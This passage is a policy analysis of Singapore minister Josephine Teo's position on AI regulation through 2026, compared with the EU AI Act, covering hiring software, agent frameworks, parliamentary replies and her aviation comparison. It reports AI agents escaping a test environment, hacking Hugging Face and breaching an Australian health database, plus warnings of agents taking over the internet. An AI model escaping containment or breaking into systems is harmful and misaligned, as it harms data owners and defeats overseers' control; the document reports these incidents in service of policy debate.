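Singapore's privacy regulator has issued guidelines on how the Personal Data Protection Act applies when companies develop and use AI, and on how open they should be about it, Yeong wrote. The law can help job applicants if the employer leaks their applications or misuses the information in them. It is much less useful to an applicant whose data the employer handled properly but whose score was unfair.

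An employer could catch the bias earliest by following the voluntary framework, which would encourage it to decide how closely a recruiter should supervise the software. The employer could also test the software for bias with AI Verify, and might find the problem before rejecting anyone. But employers can ignore the framework's advice, and small ones will also be exempt from the Workplace Fairness Act.

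The EU's hiring rules and Singapore's new law are due to start within weeks of each other. Until then, job applicants in the EU must rely on older equality and data protection laws, while those in Singapore must rely on data protection law and fair employment guidelines.

### What Teo has said about the EU law

Teo has said little in public about the AI Act. She came closest to discussing it on 16 November 2023, in a virtual interview for the European AI Alliance Assembly, while the EU was still negotiating the law. According to MDDI's *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's virtual interview* (2023), she hoped the EU's and Singapore's AI governance frameworks could become interoperable. She said they might come from "a slightly different philosophy", but that it was still worth looking for common ground. She cited as a model the work that had matched AI Verify with an American framework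 for managing AI risk. She neither praised nor criticised the EU's plans.

Teo did not mention the Act in her Financial Times interview a year later, although much of the interview was about regulation. Two weeks after that, on 20 November 2024, she and Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission exchanged an agreement to cooperate on AI safety, according to the European External Action Service's *The EU & Singapore strengthen collaboration on AI safety* (2024). The phrase "wait and see" in the South China Morning Post's *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark* is the news report's description of Singapore's approach, not a quotation from Teo.

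The NAIS update, for which Teo wrote the foreword, also does not say which approach to regulation is best. It states that the EU had enacted "comprehensive risk-based regulation", that the United States had turned towards deregulation and that others were choosing lighter frameworks. Teo's general reasons for waiting are therefore not evidence of what she thinks of the Act.

### Do the EU's delays support her caution?

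The EU's delays support part of Teo's argument. The EU had asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the technical standards for high-risk AI by August 2025, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission calls such standards voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty", because they help companies understand what to do and authorities know what to check. Many national authorities were not ready either. The EU acknowledged in the Omnibus that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Teo had warned about much the same problem when she argued that methods for checking AI were too immature to support strict requirements.

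The delay also weakened one of the main advantages of a broad law, that companies know in advance what they must do. The Omnibus took effect only six days before the original deadline for hiring systems. A company that had prepared on time had spent money complying with rules that no longer applied that year, while one that had counted on a delay had avoided that expense.

Apart from the high-risk rules, though, the EU postponed very little. It gave generators already on sale four extra months to start marking their output, but kept the bans, the other transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. It also used the same Omnibus to add a ban in response to AI-made sexual images. After the Grok scandal, Singapore held talks with X and relied on duties to limit and remove harmful content, while the EU's ban made developers responsible for reasonable safeguards before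 release. The EU adopted the ban without waiting for a perfect test, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know how well it works.

The simplest protection in the hiring example, telling applicants that software will score them, doesn't need a technical standard either. Singapore could require this at little cost, and it would make the Workplace Fairness Act easier to use, since people can hardly challenge a decision if they don't know how the employer made it.

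Singapore's approach is more flexible than the EU's, but mainly where the rules are voluntary. IMDA revised its framework for AI agents within four months. Parliament also moved quickly on election deepfakes, but the Workplace Fairness Act is due to take effect almost three years after its first vote, to give employers and workers time to prepare. Binding rules for hiring have been slow in both Singapore and the EU.

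Some Singapore companies will have to follow the EU's rules anyway. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A Singapore developer that sells hiring software in Germany will need to meet the same requirements as a German one. It may then sell the same version at home, since maintaining two products is expensive, but Singapore law does not require it to. Developers that sell only in Singapore avoid the cost of complying, so job applicants screened by their software do not get the Act's protections.

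## Did her position change in 2026?

In 2026, Teo spoke more openly about firm rules for AI, but the government did not commit to a broad AI law, a date for deciding on one, or a test for when voluntary guidance should become binding. She went furthest in September, when she compared AI with civil aviation. Over the same months, her ministry gave much the same answer each time MPs asked about binding rules.

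### The May strategy

On 6 May the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary framework for AI agents to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. She also asked how the ministry would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public when companies had no explicit duty to disclose them. MDDI (2026) pointed to the framework's advice on human approval and on telling users upfront that they are dealing with an agent. It named no trigger for enforceable standards, and undertook only to monitor how different sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

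Two weeks later, the Government of Singapore used stronger language in the NAIS update. It said it would "not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and that its plans included "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation". Both statements are weaker in context. Right after the first, the government said it had found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks, training programmes and sectoral guidance. It qualified the second by saying that Singapore's approach should remain "practical and calibrated", then turned to the separate needs of healthcare, finance, transport and critical infrastructure. The assessment could also end in a decision not to legislate. In the same update, the government says it will table a Digital Infrastructure Act to raise sustainability standards for data centres, but it does not promise a bill on AI.

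The assessment was not new either. *Governing AI*, an article in the Civil Service College's journal, ETHOS, appeared in January 2025, 16 months before the strategy. According to the article, Singapore had no horizontal AI law but would "continue to monitor developments to assess the need for one". The article also repeated several of the examples and arguments from Teo's May 2024 speech.

The May wording still mattered because it appeared in a national strategy, which carries more weight than an article for civil servants and which MPs can hold ministers to. But the words on legislation are the government's and do not appear in Teo's foreword, where she wrote that there was often "no single playbook applicable to all".

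### Three factors and no threshold

Alex Yeo, another MP, quoted the strategy back to the ministry within seven weeks. He asked which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk use of AI. He also asked whether the government would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as those about jobs.

In its written reply of 7 July, MDDI said the need for regulation depended on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It did not say how serious the harm had to be. It gave no direct answer on human oversight, though it noted that employers using AI would have to comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act.

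The three factors are reasonable, but they leave much to officials' judgment. If an employer's software rejects job applicants with no person involved, one official could apply the factors and conclude that Singapore needs a rule now, while another could decide to wait until the Workplace Fairness Act has had time to work.

MDDI did promise that the government would promptly put a response in place if the ministry found existing measures inadequate "and a suitable response can be designed". The second condition resembles the word "effective" in the strategy, and it lets the government accept that a harm is serious but decline to legislate because nobody has found a workable rule. That would be a weak reason not to require human review of automated decisions, because EU data protection law has included a right to human intervention in some of them since 2018.

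The ministry then reused its July reply. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked whether the government would make requirements mandatory for "high-consequence deployments" of agents, and MDDI (2026) referred him to its reply to Yeo. When Cassandra Lee asked about mandatory disclosure in September, the ministry cited the same three factors.

Cai had also asked what standard of care applied to companies whose agents act without human review of each decision. The standard of care is the level of caution a court expects when it decides whether someone was negligent. MDDI described the oversight and risk controls its framework recommends, but did not say whether a company that ignored them would fall below the legal standard. A court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, but neither the company nor an injured customer can be sure until a court rules on it.

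### The risks of agents

Teo was franker about agents at an IBM event on 21 July. She said the errors, risks and safety issues they create are "honestly not completely well understood", according to *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026). Fintech News Singapore quoted her as saying it would be "quite a long time" before people fully appreciated the problems. She also pointed out that most existing risk frameworks were designed for systems in which humans still take part in decisions.

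This lack of knowledge could be a reason to wait, as Teo had argued about AI in general since 2024, but it is also a reason to act, because companies are already using agents and filling the gaps may take years. The government would learn faster if companies had to report serious failures. At the event, Teo herself advised companies to take precautions by defining what each agent is for, designing suitable controls and preparing to contain any problems.

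Her remark is also in some tension with her ministry's position that many of the risks from agents extend familiar ones. Both can be true, since an agent that leaks customer data causes a familiar harm even if the chain of errors behind it is new. But existing rules are less reassuring if, as Teo said, the frameworks behind them mostly assumed human involvement.

### The aviation comparison

By September the debate about AI had become much more heated. OpenAI had revealed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Meta and Anthropic then disclosed incidents of their own. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He warned that within six to 12 months agents might be able to take over "the entire internet". Elon Musk of xAI and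 Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call, but President Trump rejected it.

Teo published a LinkedIn post on 17 September, during this debate. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, quoted much of it and did not report her taking a side on a slowdown. Teo wrote that air passengers are kept safe by thousands of standards and regulations for building and servicing aircraft and running airports and airspace, and that without them neither passengers nor crew would board. She wrote, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI", and said the practical work had to begin now.

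Some headlines went further than the post. CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) described a present need, while Teo had described a future one. The Straits Times was more cautious, using "may", but it referred to "safety regulations" where Teo had written "set-ups". That was a fair reading because she had just listed regulations among the things that make flying safe, but she did not announce any for AI.

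Taken literally, the comparison would mean a large change for Singapore. Airlines must follow safety rules, and a regulator must certify a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers. An equivalent system for AI would require approval before release, which is stricter than most of the EU AI Act. But the work Teo described for the present was testing, research, international cooperation and practical guidance. Her examples were AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the model frameworks, none of which binds companies.

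Her 2024 comparison with early cars was about a period when nobody knew which rules would work. In the aviation comparison, she described a mature system and said AI would need one. This is the clearest change in her own words during the year. She left open when AI should have such a system and which parts of it should be law.

Aviation also shows why reporting matters. Authorities wrote many of its safety rules after investigating crashes, which they could do because airlines cannot hide a crash. But an AI developer may be the only one that knows its agent has broken into someone else's system.

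### After the Australian breach

An OpenAI agent had done that in June, when it breached an Australian health database. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not alert the Australian authorities until weeks later. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September.

Chee (2026) reported in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* that Teo responded in social media posts on 2 October, calling for better cyber defences, human oversight and "clear limits on what AI can do". She wrote that the greater the possible impact of an AI system's action, the stronger the safeguards should be. Testing would provide the evidence for deciding what limits to set on AI systems "regardless of how they are deployed". In July, however, her ministry had told Yeo that the need for regulation depended partly on how people deploy AI.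 Teo may have been thinking of limits on the most powerful models, whatever their use, but she did not say who would set the limits or whether they would be legally binding.

She also gave a practical reason not to rely on developers' safeguards. Criminals can download open models and run them on their own computers, where they can more easily remove protections and hide misuse. Singapore therefore had "no better alternative" than to strengthen its own defences. This is a good reason to spend money on cybersecurity. It also suggests that a law aimed only at companies such as OpenAI would miss part of the problem, though such a law would still cover the kind of accident that had just happened in Australia.

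At least three MPs asked about the risks from agents when Parliament met that week. In a written reply on 6 October, Teo said no Singapore government agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. She added that Singapore was continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) also reported the study. In July the ministry had been studying "the appropriate regulatory stance", so the October wording leaned more clearly towards action. But stronger safeguards could still be voluntary, and AsiaOne reported no deadline for the study.

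Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, answered follow-up questions the next day. He said the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks" to account for agents' greater autonomy, as reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026). The sentence is almost identical to one in MDDI's written answer of October 2025, apart from an added "also" before the promise to monitor developments abroad. IMDA had published and revised its framework for agents in between, but the government still described its work on the rules in the same way after a year of serious incidents.

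MP Alex Yam asked Tan Kiat How whether AI developers had to notify the local authorities promptly of any incident. Tan replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" developers taking responsibility and fixing problems quickly. He argued that the country could not wait for others to say they were hacking it, and organisations had to protect themselves. That is true, but it doesn't answer Yam's question. A hospital with good defences can still benefit from a call from the developer whose agent got through them. Tan did say the government would keep reviewing its existing incident-reporting rules for possible updates.

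The government is more willing to discuss binding duties for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. In May, MDDI (2026) said it was reviewing the obligations of infrastructure owners, which it can already enforce under the Cybersecurity Act. Tan Kiat How said that regulators were working with operators on the safeguards they needed, "whether voluntary or not". Any new binding rules on AI may therefore apply to these operators first, under that Act.

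IMDA's voluntary testing guide for agents and voluntary accreditation scheme for testing firms followed on 14 October. On 4 November another senior minister of state in the ministry, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and other countries to develop safeguards and standards for agents. The aim was to support wider use of agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

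### Firmer rules abroad than at home?

Other Singapore ministers were asking for more international action on AI safety. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that it was too late to ask for a safety pause, but that new institutions could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). He wanted common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international body, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). That month, Singapore also joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards for the most advanced models.

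Balakrishnan was blunter than Teo about the danger. At an Asia Society discussion, he said anyone claiming absolute control of an AI system's kill switch "is fooling you", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). But he opposed halting AI development, and compared safeguards to the brakes and seat belts of a fast car.

Singapore seems to want firmer rules abroad than it has adopted at home, partly for a good reason. Most of the companies that build the most powerful models are in the United States and China. Singapore has little influence over how they train those models, and a small country that imposed strict conditions alone might lose access to some products. An international agreement would apply the same conditions in many markets.

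This reason does not apply to Singapore's own employers, banks and hospitals, which Parliament can regulate without anyone else's agreement. It is also only partly convincing for foreign developers. Singapore already threatens foreign social media companies with fines if they disobey orders about election deepfakes, so it could try to make AI developers report incidents that affect Singapore systems. So far, it has relied on requests. Senior Minister K. Shanmugam said on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had asked major AI companies for full and immediate transparency, according to *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026).

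The UN proposal is also gradual, since countries in a framework convention, such as the one on climate change, usually agree on general aims first and negotiate detailed obligations later. This is close to Teo's preference for adding rules one at a time. If the negotiations produced binding duties for companies, Singapore would probably need a domestic law to enforce them, much as countries write international aviation standards into national law.

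### The case for a shift, and the case against

The best evidence for a real shift is that Teo now describes a different problem. In 2024 most of her examples involved people using AI to do something wrong, so there was a person to hold responsible. By October 2026 she was also warning that an AI system could misunderstand its instructions or take actions nobody intended. Laws against hacking generally punish people who knowingly break into a computer, so they are hard to apply when an AI agent breaks in by itself and its developer finds out two months later. If Teo takes this problem as seriously as her posts suggest, her earlier argument that existing laws cover many of the harms is weaker than it was, and she may be preparing the public for new rules when she talks about limits and aviation-style regulation.

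One reason to think Teo's position did not change is that the government introduced no general duties for AI developers or for companies that use agents. Its new measures for agents were guidance, tests and accreditation. Teo had also never ruled out legislation. She said in 2022 that digital laws would arrive piece by piece, and in 2024 that some uses of AI would need extra rules. All her 2026 statements are consistent with that approach.

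The stronger case is that Teo's position on regulation did not change in 2026, although her view of what AI will eventually need did. Her aviation comparison deserves to be taken seriously. But if she had decided to move towards binding rules, she could have given Lim a trigger or Yeo a threshold, or opened a consultation on reporting incidents, without committing Singapore to a broad AI law.
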